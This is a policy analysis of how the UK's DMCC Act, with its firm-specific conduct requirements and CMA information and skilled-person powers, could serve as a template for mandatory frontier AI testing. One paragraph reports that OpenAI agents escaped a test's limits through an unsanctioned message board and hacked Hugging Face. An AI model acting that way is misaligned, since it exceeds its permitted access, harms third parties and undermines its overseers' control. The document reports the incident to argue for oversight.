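# Firm-specific conduct requirements under the UK's DMCC Act as a model for frontier AI testing

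## Voluntary testing of frontier AI in the UK and the case for legal powers

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (the DMCC Act) lets the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), write binding rules for one named firm at a time. Parliament passed this part of the Act with the largest technology companies in mind, reasoning that their businesses differ too much for a single rulebook. The developers of the most advanced AI models pose a similar difficulty for safety policy. There are few of them, their products change within months, and no British law lets a public body require a model to be tested before its release. Firm-specific rules might fill that gap better than one set of duties for every developer, but they might also create problems of their own.

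### Frontier models and what testers look for

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so one that counted as frontier in 2024 may no longer count two years later. Generality makes these models hard to test. A single model can draft letters, write software, look for security flaws and explain laboratory procedures, so its developer cannot check it against one intended use the way a heart valve maker can.

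Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before the developer releases it or puts it to wide internal use. To measure capabilities, testers give the model tasks that would matter to someone planning serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, and record which ones it completes. To test safeguards, they try to persuade or trick the model into giving help that its developer has trained it to refuse. A capable model with strong safeguards may be acceptable as an online service, because the developer keeps it on its own servers and can change or withdraw it. The judgement is harder for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot get the copies back. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, said, "Released models cannot be recalled,"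 in a speech reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026).

This covers only part of what British officials mean by AI safety. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, gives the government's definition as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. It also notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are and how likely they are. Testing cannot settle that disagreement, but it can reduce the guesswork about what a given model can do.

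The results also go out of date fast. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament in September, cited government tests showing that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That is about a fivefold increase each year, and most of the newest models were well ahead of the trend. If Parliament fixed a list of tests in a statute, the tests could be too easy before the statute came into force.

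### The AI Security Institute and access by consent

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs these tests. Ministers founded it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its researchers build tests and run them on models that developers give them access to, but they have no power to demand access to a model or delay its release.

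Their access rests on a political understanding. Greg Clark, then chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said in May 2024 that the Bletchley summit had produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. But Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported the committee's finding that the institute had already failed to get access to some developers' models for the pre-deployment testing that was supposed to be a focus of its work. The MPs wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused. A government can do that without a statute, but it only works on firms that mind being named.

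Access looks better now, at least among the largest American developers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, said that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. The next day, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind answered questions at a parliamentary hearing on topics including their work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Voluntary cooperation can therefore produce access, sometimes a good deal of it, but it does not guarantee access to the next model or settle the terms that determine how useful a test is, such as how many days the testers get and whether they see the version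 that the public will use.

AISI's testing is also limited by its funding. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports Metreweli's figures of £80 million a year for AISI and more than £2 trillion for worldwide spending on AI, or roughly £25,000 for each pound AISI receives. This ratio overstates the gap, because worldwide AI spending covers far more than frontier model development, and testing a model costs much less than building one. Still, a legal right of access would be of little use to AISI without enough staff to exercise it, and a duty to send it every new model at once could leave it with less time for the models that matter most.

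Events in the summer of 2026 increased the pressure on the voluntary arrangement. Narayan's statement described several cases in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported incidents, which shows that testing itself carries risk. In July, OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised that case in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, how confident ministers were in the developers' own testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

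### The promised law

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech after the election, which listed the bills the new Labour government planned to introduce, made a weaker commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this wording somewhat more tentative than the manifesto's.

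Leading developers had committed to restrict development if the risks proved unacceptable, and for a time Labour planned to write such commitments into law. Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, said the party would work to make them mandatory. In 2025 the campaign group ControlAI noted his pledge but pointed out that the commitments were still voluntary. It proposed going further by making AISI an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards for frontier models.

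Neither happened. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill, though it covered cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, and Jones noted that the government had yet to introduce one. Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. His government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where ControlAI had wanted to place its proposed regulator. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attends Cabinet and works from the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department.

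The UK has no AI statute, but other laws apply to AI. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists areas where existing legislation and regulators cover it, including data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. Most of that law concerns how people and companies use AI, and even for those uses the arrangement has weaknesses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body co-ordinates the regulators, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems.

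Narayan has given a more unusual reason for doing without a bill. At Labour's autumn conference he argued that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI beyond human control, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) put the claim to lawyers in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers of the firm CMS thought the minister was overstating the position, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners but is not prohibited from training. For present purposes, a larger weakness is that this kind of copyright law does little to restrict a model that a company trains in California and sells in Britain. In Getty Images' case against Stability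 AI, Getty dropped its claim over training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. Copyright law also wouldn't let AISI examine a model before it is sold.

### The ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, makes the most detailed official case for new powers. It is the first report of a long inquiry into AI by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the business department, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne. The committee called AISI's work invaluable but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a model before release or hears of an incident, and if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety, the company has no obligation to act on AISI's conclusion.

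The committee counted ten gaps in the UK's framework:

1. no definitions of acceptable harm or thresholds of risk
2. no statutory powers for model access
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
4. insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
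8. insufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. insufficient protection for whistleblowers

The second gap matters most for testing, because several of the others depend on it. An outside body can hardly verify a safety claim about a model it has not examined, and a regulator that halted a release without test results would be acting on suspicion. But a useful testing law would need some form of threshold (the first gap) and power to stop a release (the seventh) as well as access. Suppose AISI had a legal right to test a model and found that it could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Without a threshold, nobody could say whether the model had failed, and without a power to stop the release, the developer could go ahead with it anyway.

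The fourth gap makes "pre-deployment" harder to define. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and the Hugging Face incident began in a test. A duty that applied only on the day of public release would not cover this earlier use and testing.

The committee made recommendations on each gap and advised against relying on any one remedy. It described five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation leading to a convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. It said that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept, with research institutions informing those decisions.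 It also wanted the cooperation on which AISI relies protected and strengthened, but legal compulsion could weaken it. Engineers who now explain a model's weaknesses freely might leave those conversations to lawyers once AISI can issue orders. The committee was right that the UK could lose this goodwill, though a well-drafted power could reduce the risk, for instance by leaving voluntary testing in place and compelling only a firm that declines.

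The MPs also concluded that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep pace with technological change. This is a reason not to write the content of tests into statute, but it leaves open who should write the tests and whether they should be the same for every firm.

### The government's position in December 2026

Through the autumn, ministers avoided ruling out legislation. In September a government spokesperson said that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the Cabinet Office announced that it would explore stronger protections against AI risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already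 before Parliament. He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though the law does not currently require them to comply.

Burnham has emphasised diplomacy. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the body of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister, that nations must agree on a core principle of human control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) lists four principles that Burnham wants the country to follow, including transparency and independent verification, and notes that he did not commit to new laws. The UK will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, which the government hopes to use to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

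Metreweli's speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December made the issue harder to defer. She called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight models, before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where the law requires testing. The next day, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing on BBC One's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. He said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main reason, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026), was that the leading models come first from the United States and later from China, and a British law that cut off the country's access to them would be "counterproductive".

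Reynolds was answering two proposals at once, and his argument is much stronger against a law to slow frontier development than against a law on testing. A law to slow development would probably fail, because no British statute can set the pace of research in San Francisco or Hangzhou. A testing law could succeed without changing that pace, because it would only need to let the government find out what a model can do before British hospitals and banks come to depend on it. It would not remove the risks, but that is no reason to reject it. The fear of losing access does apply to a testing law, as it does to any condition that a developer must meet before selling in Britain.

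The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and Reynolds both acknowledged that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. The committee concluded that the UK needs domestic powers alongside a convention, while Reynolds concluded that it should seek the international agreement first. Their positions may be closer than the broadcast suggested. According to Business Quarter, Burnham's plans for the G20 keep open the option of introducing protections before the negotiations finish. If ministers take that option, they will have to decide what kind of legal duty to create.

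### Two designs for a testing law

A uniform duty applies in the same words to every firm above a threshold. For example, a statute could require every developer that trains a model with more than a stated amount of computing power to test, before release, whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. A firm-specific requirement, also called a bespoke or tailored requirement, is a legal duty written for one named firm. For example, a regulator could order one developer to give AISI its next model thirty days before launch, with the safeguards switched off, because that developer's previous model had scored unusually well on hacking tests.

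Labour's manifesto promise, which refers to "the handful of companies", would fit either a general law with a threshold so high that only a few firms cross it or a power to deal with those firms individually. The small number matters more for the second design, because a regulator can study five developers closely but not five hundred.

Uniform duties and firm-specific requirements differ in who decides the detail and when, and either can be strict or lenient. Under a uniform duty, the legislature settles most of the detail in advance, and every firm can read what its rivals must do. Under a firm-specific requirement, the legislature grants a power and sets its limits, and a regulator decides the content later, with knowledge of the particular firm. This suits a technology whose test results go out of date within months. It also depends more on the regulator, which must be expert enough to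 write sensible rules and determined enough to resist a company that knows its own models far better than any official does.

The DMCC Act shows the second design in operation, because the CMA has already used it to write rules for individual companies. Parliament wrote the Act to deal with market power, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a firm's next model might be. Any lessons for AI testing therefore have to come from the Act's procedures for selecting a firm, drafting a rule for that firm alone, and handling the firm's objections.

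## How the DMCC Act makes rules for a single firm

A firm comes under the UK's digital markets regime in two stages. The CMA first designates it as having strategic market status (SMS), a legal status that covers one digital activity, such as running a search engine. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, binding rules on the firm's conduct in that activity. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 became law on 24 May 2024, and the powers took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the CMA's *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024).

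Suppose that most British travellers book hotels through one website. Few hotels can afford to leave it, and many suspect that it pushes them down the results unless they pay for promotion. Ordinary competition law forbids some abuses by powerful firms, but a case can take years and mostly concerns what the firm has already done. Under the DMCC Act, the CMA can set rules for the site in advance.

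### Designation

Sections 2 to 18 of the Act deal with designation. The CMA may designate a firm only if the activity has a link to the UK and the firm has substantial and entrenched market power, a position of strategic significance and a large enough turnover.

The activity comes first because it sets the scope of everything that follows. A digital activity is a service provided over the internet, digital content such as software, or anything else a firm does for the purposes of either. The service or content can be free. The CMA can treat several activities as one if they have similar purposes or work together for a specific purpose, so it could combine the pages that travellers see with the system that hotels use to list their rooms. The CMA's *Digital markets competition regime guidance* (CMA194, 2024) says the CMA will interpret these conditions broadly.

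The CMA describes the activity by its overall purpose and gives examples of products that fall within it. When the firm launches a new product, it must work out whether the description covers it. The CMA therefore does not need a new investigation for every launch. A law on frontier AI would need a similar approach.

The link to the UK is easy to establish. An activity qualifies if it has a significant number of UK users, if the firm does business in the UK in relation to it, or if it is likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade. The firm needs no office or server in the country. This avoids the difficulty Getty faced in its copyright claim against Stability AI, where the place of training mattered.

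Market power is the hardest condition to prove. A firm has it when customers lack good alternatives or find it difficult to switch to them. A firm can have market power even if its service is free, because without strong rivals it can let quality slip instead of raising prices. The power must be "substantial" in extent and "entrenched", which rules out a firm whose lead is only temporary.

To judge whether a firm's market power is substantial and entrenched, the CMA must look at least five years ahead and consider what would probably happen if it did not designate the firm. It starts from the market as it stands, then considers whether new technology, new competitors or other regulation would remove the firm's power. It does not try to predict exactly how the industry will develop. Substantial power now will generally support a finding that the power is entrenched, unless there is clear and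 convincing evidence that coming changes will end it. In practice, the firm has to provide that evidence.

A five-year forecast is reasonable for a booking site whose position depends on listings and habits built up over a decade. It would make less sense for an AI developer whose lead might last a few months, so it would not be sensible to copy this condition unchanged into a testing law.

A firm can meet the strategic significance condition in any of four ways:

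- it has reached a significant size or scale in the activity
- a significant number of other businesses use the activity in their own work
- its position would allow it to extend its market power into a range of other activities
- its position allows it to determine or substantially influence how other firms behave

The booking site would probably qualify on the second ground alone. For the third ground, the CMA considers whether the firm could extend its power and does not have to show that the firm intends to.

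The turnover condition, the only one with numbers, requires the firm or its corporate group to have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. All of the group's business counts, including any unrelated to the internet. The CMA uses the latest twelve months for which it can estimate turnover, or the twelve months before that if turnover was higher then, so a single year below the thresholds does not stop a firm from meeting the condition.

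Ministers added this condition after companies asked for more certainty about whom the regime would cover. Smaller firms can tell from it that they won't be covered, but large firms learn much less. The law firm RPC's *New CMA Guidance on the Digital Markets Regime published for consultation* predicted disputes over market power and strategic significance because the criteria are subjective. The CMA has confirmed that neither criterion has a numerical threshold and that it decides both on the balance of probabilities, after considering all the evidence together. This flexibility lets one test cover very different businesses, but it also leaves firms a lot to dispute.

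The CMA needs reasonable grounds to begin an investigation. It then has nine months to finish, which it can extend in certain circumstances. It publishes a notice describing the firm and the activity, invites evidence, and usually demands information from the firm and others in the market. It must consult the public on its proposed decision, and the firm can put its case to the decision-makers in person. If the CMA misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to designate the firm.

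In an overview written while the Bill was before Parliament, the CMA (2024) called designation the gateway into the regime and said that it involved no finding of wrongdoing. This is useful for a regulator that wants to act before harm occurs, because it can start supervising a firm without accusing it of anything.

A designation lasts five years. The CMA must start a new investigation at least nine months before it ends to decide whether to renew it. The CMA can start one earlier if, for instance, the market has changed or the firm has sold part of the business. A firm can also ask for an early review. If the CMA refuses, for twelve months it will not consider more evidence from the firm on whether to hold one.

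### The conduct requirement

To set rules for how the designated booking site treats hotels, the CMA must also impose a conduct requirement, which it does by giving the firm a notice under section 19. The CMA can consult on its first requirements during the designation investigation and impose them on the day of designation or soon after.

Every requirement must serve at least one of three objectives. Fair dealing means that the firm treats users fairly and that they can deal with it on reasonable terms. Open choices means that users can choose freely and easily between the firm's services and those of other companies. Trust and transparency means that users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it. "Users" includes businesses, so both hotels and travellers count.

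A requirement must also belong to one of the thirteen types listed in section 20. The list is closed: the CMA cannot add to it. Five of the types oblige a firm to do something:

- trade on fair and reasonable terms
- have effective ways of handling complaints and disputes
- give users clear, relevant and accurate information about the activity
- explain changes that are likely to affect users materially, with reasonable notice
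- present options and default settings so that users can make good decisions for themselves

The other eight prevent a firm from doing something:

- discriminating against particular users or groups of users
- using its position in the activity to favour its own products
- running its other activities in a way that materially strengthens its position in the designated one
- requiring or encouraging people who use one of its products to use others alongside the designated service
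- restricting interoperability, the ability of other companies' products to work with its own
- restricting whether or how people can use the designated activity
- using data unfairly
- restricting people's ability to use other companies' products

These types are broad, and the CMA has some freedom in wording a rule. If it wanted to stop unfair use of data, it could ban a particular use or order the firm to handle the data in a particular way. The CMA can also regulate some conduct outside the designated activity, because it can ban a firm from using its other activities to strengthen its position. If the booking site owned a popular map app, for example, the CMA could stop it from designing the app so that rival booking services no longer worked with it.

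The subject matter of conduct requirements is still narrow, because the objectives concern fair treatment, choice and information. The CMA would struggle to justify requiring the booking site to inspect its hotels for fire risks, however sensible that might be.

The CMA drafts a requirement in three steps. It first decides what the rule should achieve, which is usually more specific than the statutory objective. For the booking site, the aim might be that hotels can find out why they rank where they do in the results, and that the site does not demote them arbitrarily.

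Next, the CMA decides whether to set an outcome and leave the method to the firm, which it prefers when the outcome is easy to measure, or to specify actions, as it typically does otherwise. Fair ranking is hard to measure from outside, so the CMA would probably tell the site to publish its main ranking factors and warn hotels before changing them. Even when it specifies actions, its starting point is a general instruction that leaves the firm some freedom. It is more likely to write detailed instructions if the firm has failed to comply with general ones, or if a clear and persistent problem calls for specific steps.

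Finally, the CMA checks that the requirement is proportionate. The requirement must be effective and no more onerous than its aim requires, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to that aim. If several options would work equally well, the CMA must choose the least onerous. It considers the effects on the firm, its competitors, its business customers and consumers, including any loss of safety, privacy or innovation. It does not usually put a precise figure on these effects, and it expects the firm and others to provide evidence of the effects they predict. The Act also requires it to have particular regard to the likely benefits for consumers.

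Section 21 sets out what the notice must contain. The CMA has to state:

- the requirement and the activity it applies to
- its reasons, including the objective, the expected benefits and the permitted type
- the date on which the requirement comes into force
- the last day of the designation period
- how the requirement interacts with any others on the same firm

The CMA must publish the notice, so even a rule for one firm is public. Hotels could read what the booking site had to do for them, and other companies could see how the CMA reasons before it set rules for them. Publication addresses one worry about firm-specific rules, that a regulator and a large company might settle the terms in private. A law on AI testing could not require everything to be published, because a description of a dangerous-capability test might help a developer train its model to pass or help someone misuse the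 model.

The CMA can also publish interpretative notes, which explain how it interprets a requirement and give examples of conduct that would probably comply with it or breach it. The notes are not binding in the way the requirement is, so the firm can take a different approach if it can show the CMA that it still meets the requirement. For example, the booking site might have to give "reasonable notice" of ranking changes, and the CMA might suggest thirty days in its notes. The site could give twenty days' notice if it could show that this was reasonable.

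### What can change, and how fast

The parts of the regime closest to a firm's daily conduct are the easiest to change.

| Part of the regime | Who can change it | What the change involves |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretative notes | The CMA | A new version, usually after discussion with the firm and others |
| A conduct requirement | The CMA | Public consultation, a new assessment of proportionality and a revised notice |
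| The permitted types and the turnover thresholds | The Secretary of State | Regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve |
| The three objectives and the main conditions for designation | Parliament | A new Act |

If the booking site replaced its list of results with an AI assistant that recommended one hotel, a requirement about the order of the list would achieve very little. The CMA could propose a new version covering recommendations, consult on it and give the firm a revised notice. It would have to show that the new version served one of the three objectives, fell within a permitted type and was proportionate, as it did for the original. It would not need to designate the firm again as long as the activity remained substantially the same.

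The Act sets no timetable for imposing or varying a requirement, so the speed depends largely on the CMA. It can make a small correction quickly, but a major change needs more evidence, and the CMA may take into account what other businesses have invested on the basis of the old rule. For instance, if hotels had paid for software to track the published ranking factors, the CMA would have a reason to make the change gradually.

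The CMA must keep every requirement under review, and it can revoke one after a public consultation. It might do so if technology has made the rule pointless, the rule has caused unintended problems, or competition has improved enough to make it unnecessary. Requirements normally lapse when the designation ends. If the CMA designates the firm again, it can carry them over, with or without changes.

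The Secretary of State can also alter the list of permitted types under section 20(4), but this is slower because the regulations take effect only if both Houses approve them. A minister could use this power to add "submit products for safety testing" as a fourteenth type, but could not use it to change the objectives in section 19. The CMA could therefore impose the new type of requirement only for fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. A test of whether a chatbot misleads its customers might serve one of these objectives. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon almost certainly would not, since its main purpose would be to protect people who may never have used the model.

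For frontier AI, the arrangement is more useful as a template than as a source of legal powers. Parliament could set the purposes of testing in statute, ministers could revise the categories of test, and a regulator could put the details in notices. If the tests became too easy, the regulator would need to change only the notices.

### The participative approach

Lawyers, trade bodies and publishers often describe the regime as participative, meaning that the CMA works out its measures with the firm and others affected before deciding on them. In its guidance, the CMA uses the word for a way of resolving compliance problems. If a firm has reported a concern promptly and dealt with it in good faith, the CMA may seek a "participative resolution" through talks, a letter setting out the CMA's concerns, or voluntary undertakings from the firm. It may then keep formal enforcement for cases where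 this would not work.

The chapter on conduct requirements describes much the same practice under the name "engagement". The CMA starts by publishing an outline of the process and a timetable. It may invite evidence on the problems and how a requirement might solve them. It then holds calls, meetings and workshops with the firm and others in the market, including "teach-ins" where a company explains its business or technology. After that, it publishes a draft requirement, usually with draft interpretative notes, and asks for written responses. Once it has imposed the requirement, it may allow an implementation period, during which it expects the firm to discuss its compliance plans with the CMA and the businesses affected.

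Of these steps, the Act requires only the public consultation. The rest is the CMA's practice, and the CMA has reserved the right to depart from its guidance where it has good reason. It also does not need the firm's agreement. It can listen to the booking site for months and then impose a rule that the site opposes, with penalties for a breach. AISI's arrangements, by contrast, are voluntary. A firm has more reason to propose a workable rule when it knows that the regulator will otherwise write one without its help.

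Companies wanted to know more about how this would work. In its response to the draft guidance, the trade association techUK passed on a question about what the participative approach would involve when the CMA developed and monitored requirements. The law firm Freshfields noted that the CMA expected firms to come forward early to help find the least onerous measure. Freshfields wanted more clarity on when the CMA would use a conduct requirement and when it would use its other main tool, the pro-competition intervention, which addresses the causes of a firm's market power. That request is reasonable, because a firm can hardly help design a measure without knowing which kind the CMA is considering.

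Commenting on an earlier plan for the regime, *Festina lente (make haste, slowly)*, by the claimants' law firm Hausfeld, warned that platforms would have considerable scope to influence the codes that would bind them. The CMA's main protection against this is that hotels and rival booking sites, which have money at stake, can tell it when the firm's account is wrong. A regulator of AI testing would have fewer such informants. A bank can say whether a model it uses is reliable, but it may know nothing about how the model behaves when someone asks for help with a cyberattack. The regulator would have to rely more on AISI's tests, independent researchers and whistleblowers.

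### Why the UK did not write one list for every platform

The regime grew out of the 2019 Furman review, in which a panel led by the economist Jason Furman studied digital competition for the UK government. The review proposed a new Digital Markets Unit and a code of conduct for platforms with strategic market status, which it defined as "a position of control over other parties' market access", according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Unlocking digital competition*. The panel left the unit and interested parties to settle the code's scope and content together, as the Centre for Competition Policy (2019) explained. According to Computer Weekly, the panel thought the unit might need to enforce the code only rarely if it discussed acceptable practice with companies at the outset.

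When the UK Government consulted on the plan in July 2021, it still proposed a code. The code would promote fair trading, open choices, and trust and transparency, which became the Act's three objectives with little change. The consultation drew 105 written responses, and many respondents wanted requirements tailored to the harms associated with each firm. The UK Government's *A new pro-competition regime for digital markets* (2022) accepted this. Legislation would set out categories of requirement, and the regulator would decide the precise rules for each firm based on the evidence. Parliament kept that division in sections 19 and 20.

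The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, took a different approach. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms connect businesses with consumers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes thresholds including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, together with either €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion. The company can contest this presumption. Once the European Commission designates it as a gatekeeper, the company has six months to comply with the duties listed in the law itself.

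Some items on the European list closely resemble items in section 20, such as those on platforms that favour their own products. But the European list imposes duties directly. A gatekeeper must not rank its own services above similar ones from competitors, whether or not anyone has shown that it does so. Section 20 only permits the CMA to impose requirements, so a designated firm has no equivalent duty under the DMCC Act until the CMA has consulted, given its reasons and imposed one.

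The European approach has clear advantages. Companies can read their duties before designation, the Commission does not have to justify each duty again for each company, and a gatekeeper cannot bargain for lighter rules than its competitors have. However, a duty that removes a real obstacle in one market may forbid something harmless, or even useful, in another. Ministers emphasised this difference, calling the British regime more flexible and targeted than those emerging elsewhere. They presented it as an opportunity created by Brexit and argued that it would support innovation better.

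The EU regime also allows some tailoring. Some duties apply only to particular services, such as search engines or messaging apps. The Commission can specify how an individual gatekeeper must carry out certain duties, and it can update the duties to some extent without a new law. But the EU still starts with general rules and adds detail for individual firms where necessary, whereas the UK starts with the individual firm.

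The News Media Association represents publishers, who depend on large platforms for readers and advertising. In its response to the CMA's draft guidance, it argued that the EU's Digital Markets Act had shown how much leeway broad requirements can give the firms they bind. It accepted that the CMA might prefer to set outcomes, but wanted the regulator to consider more prescriptive rules in every case. This is partly a criticism of uniform law, which has to be general to cover many firms. But it applies to the British regime too, because the CMA also prefers to start with general instructions, even though writing rules for a single firm allows it to be more precise.

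The British approach was also slow to take effect. Hausfeld had warned that meaningful intervention might be years away, and almost six years passed between the Furman review and the start of the CMA's powers. Much of that time went on consultation and legislation, so it is weak evidence of how fast the CMA can write a rule now that the Act is in force. A minister who chose this model for AI would still have to pass a law, equip a regulator, designate the firms and draft the requirements before any developer had a new duty. A uniform statute could skip the last two steps.

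Some consumer groups and media organisations wanted the new unit to consider the interests of citizens as well as consumers, which would have brought in wider social questions. Most respondents opposed a role beyond competition, and some feared that a reference to citizens would be vague and lead the regulator to overreach. In its 2022 response, the UK Government agreed with them and limited the objective to competition for the benefit of consumers. The limits on the CMA's objectives were therefore deliberate, and a regime for testing frontier AI would need purposes of its own.

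It would also need a large staff. The CMA planned to have around 200 people working on digital markets by the time the regime began, including data scientists, engineers, economists and lawyers, although it expected to designate very few firms. Ministers decided to recover part of the cost through a levy on those firms. Some respondents had objected that a levy might tempt the regulator to raise money by designating more companies than necessary, and the government kept public funding alongside the levy.

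## How the DMCC Act compels tests, monitors compliance and punishes breaches

Even a regulator with 200 specialists depends on the companies it supervises for most of what it knows about their products. If the hotel booking site claims that its ranking treats every hotel alike, internal documents may not show whether it does so when travellers search. Section 69 of the DMCC Act, *Power to require information*, lets the CMA order the site to run a test and hand over the results. This power is the closest thing in the digital markets regime to the testing of AI models.

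### Ordering a company to run a test

The CMA uses the power by sending an information notice, which must state when, where and in what form the recipient has to provide the information, and what may happen if it does not. The CMA can also make the recipient obtain or generate information, or collect and keep information that it would not otherwise have. To get that information, the CMA can tell the recipient to vary its usual conduct towards some or all users, or to "perform a specified demonstration or test".

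If the CMA suspected the booking site of demoting hotels that did not pay for promotion, it could order the site to run thousands of simulated searches. Each search would include two hotels that were identical except that one paid, and the site would report where each appeared. The CMA could also order an A/B test, which shows two versions of a service to different groups of users and compares the results. For two weeks, one group of travellers might see the usual ranking while another saw a ranking that ignored payment. Two law firms give similar examples when describing a government proposal to extend these powers to the CMA's other work. Wiggin mentions simulated outputs and demonstrations, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* mentions A/B tests.

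The CMA can also send a notice to recipients that are not designated firms, including rivals, customers and companies it is still deciding whether to designate, as long as the information is relevant to its work on digital markets. A recipient outside the UK must have some connection with the regime or the country, but doing business in the UK is enough, and the information can be stored anywhere. A similar rule for AI would cover a Californian developer that sells subscriptions in Britain.

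With a power like this, an AI regulator could order a developer to test an unreleased model on a set of hacking tasks, with its safeguards switched off, and report the scores. The CMA could not give that order under section 69, because a model's skill at hacking has little to do with market power or the fair treatment of users. The EU's AI Act includes a power designed for evaluating models. Section 69 also sets no pass mark. If the CMA dislikes a test result, it must use a conduct requirement or another power to make the firm change anything.

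A further weakness for AI is that the company runs the test itself. A model's score can depend heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, and a developer hoping to release a model soon has little reason to try hard. Under section 71 the CMA can supervise the work or watch a test, but only if a designated firm, or one under investigation for a breach, has already failed to comply with a notice or to help an outside expert. Even then, it can demand access to services and information anywhere, including remotely, but not to premises, equipment or people outside the UK. If these rules applied to a model running in an American data centre, British officials could use the model online but could not inspect the machines or question the engineers. AISI already runs its own tests on models that developers share with it, so a law that copied only section 69 could give it less than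 it now gets by consent.

The Act makes the CMA publish its conduct requirements, but not its information notices. The CMA could therefore order a test without outsiders knowing, which makes it hard to judge how often it has used the power. An AI regulator would need some of this secrecy for dangerous-capability tests, but Parliament could still ask for a yearly count of the tests ordered and the firms involved.

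### Outside experts and named managers

Section 79 partly solves the problem of a firm testing itself. The CMA can appoint a "skilled person", someone it considers qualified to report on a particular matter, and make the firm pay. Or it can tell the firm to appoint the expert, but the CMA must approve the choice and the terms, including the fee. It can use this power on a designated firm, a firm under investigation for a breach, or a firm it is considering designating.

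The firm must give the expert all the help they reasonably need, including access to staff, equipment and services. For the booking site, the CMA might choose a statistician to examine whether the ranking favours hotels that pay. The firm's duty to help has the same geographical limits as the CMA's own right of access, so the statistician could not insist on visiting an overseas office.

This is a better starting point than section 69 for independent AI testing. A regulator could appoint AISI or a private testing company, specify what it should examine, and charge the developer for the work. That would reduce AISI's costs, and the power to approve fees and other terms would make it harder for a developer to hire a lenient tester. Good testers might still be scarce, because few people know how to test a frontier model for help with biological weapons, and some of them work for the developers.

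The Act also makes individual managers responsible for some of these duties. When the CMA sends an information notice to a designated firm or one under investigation for a breach, it can require the firm to name a senior manager who is able to ensure the firm complies. The firm must warn that person of the consequences of failure, which can include a personal fine. If the booking site named its head of search and then delayed a test for months, that manager could be held responsible.

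### Compliance reports

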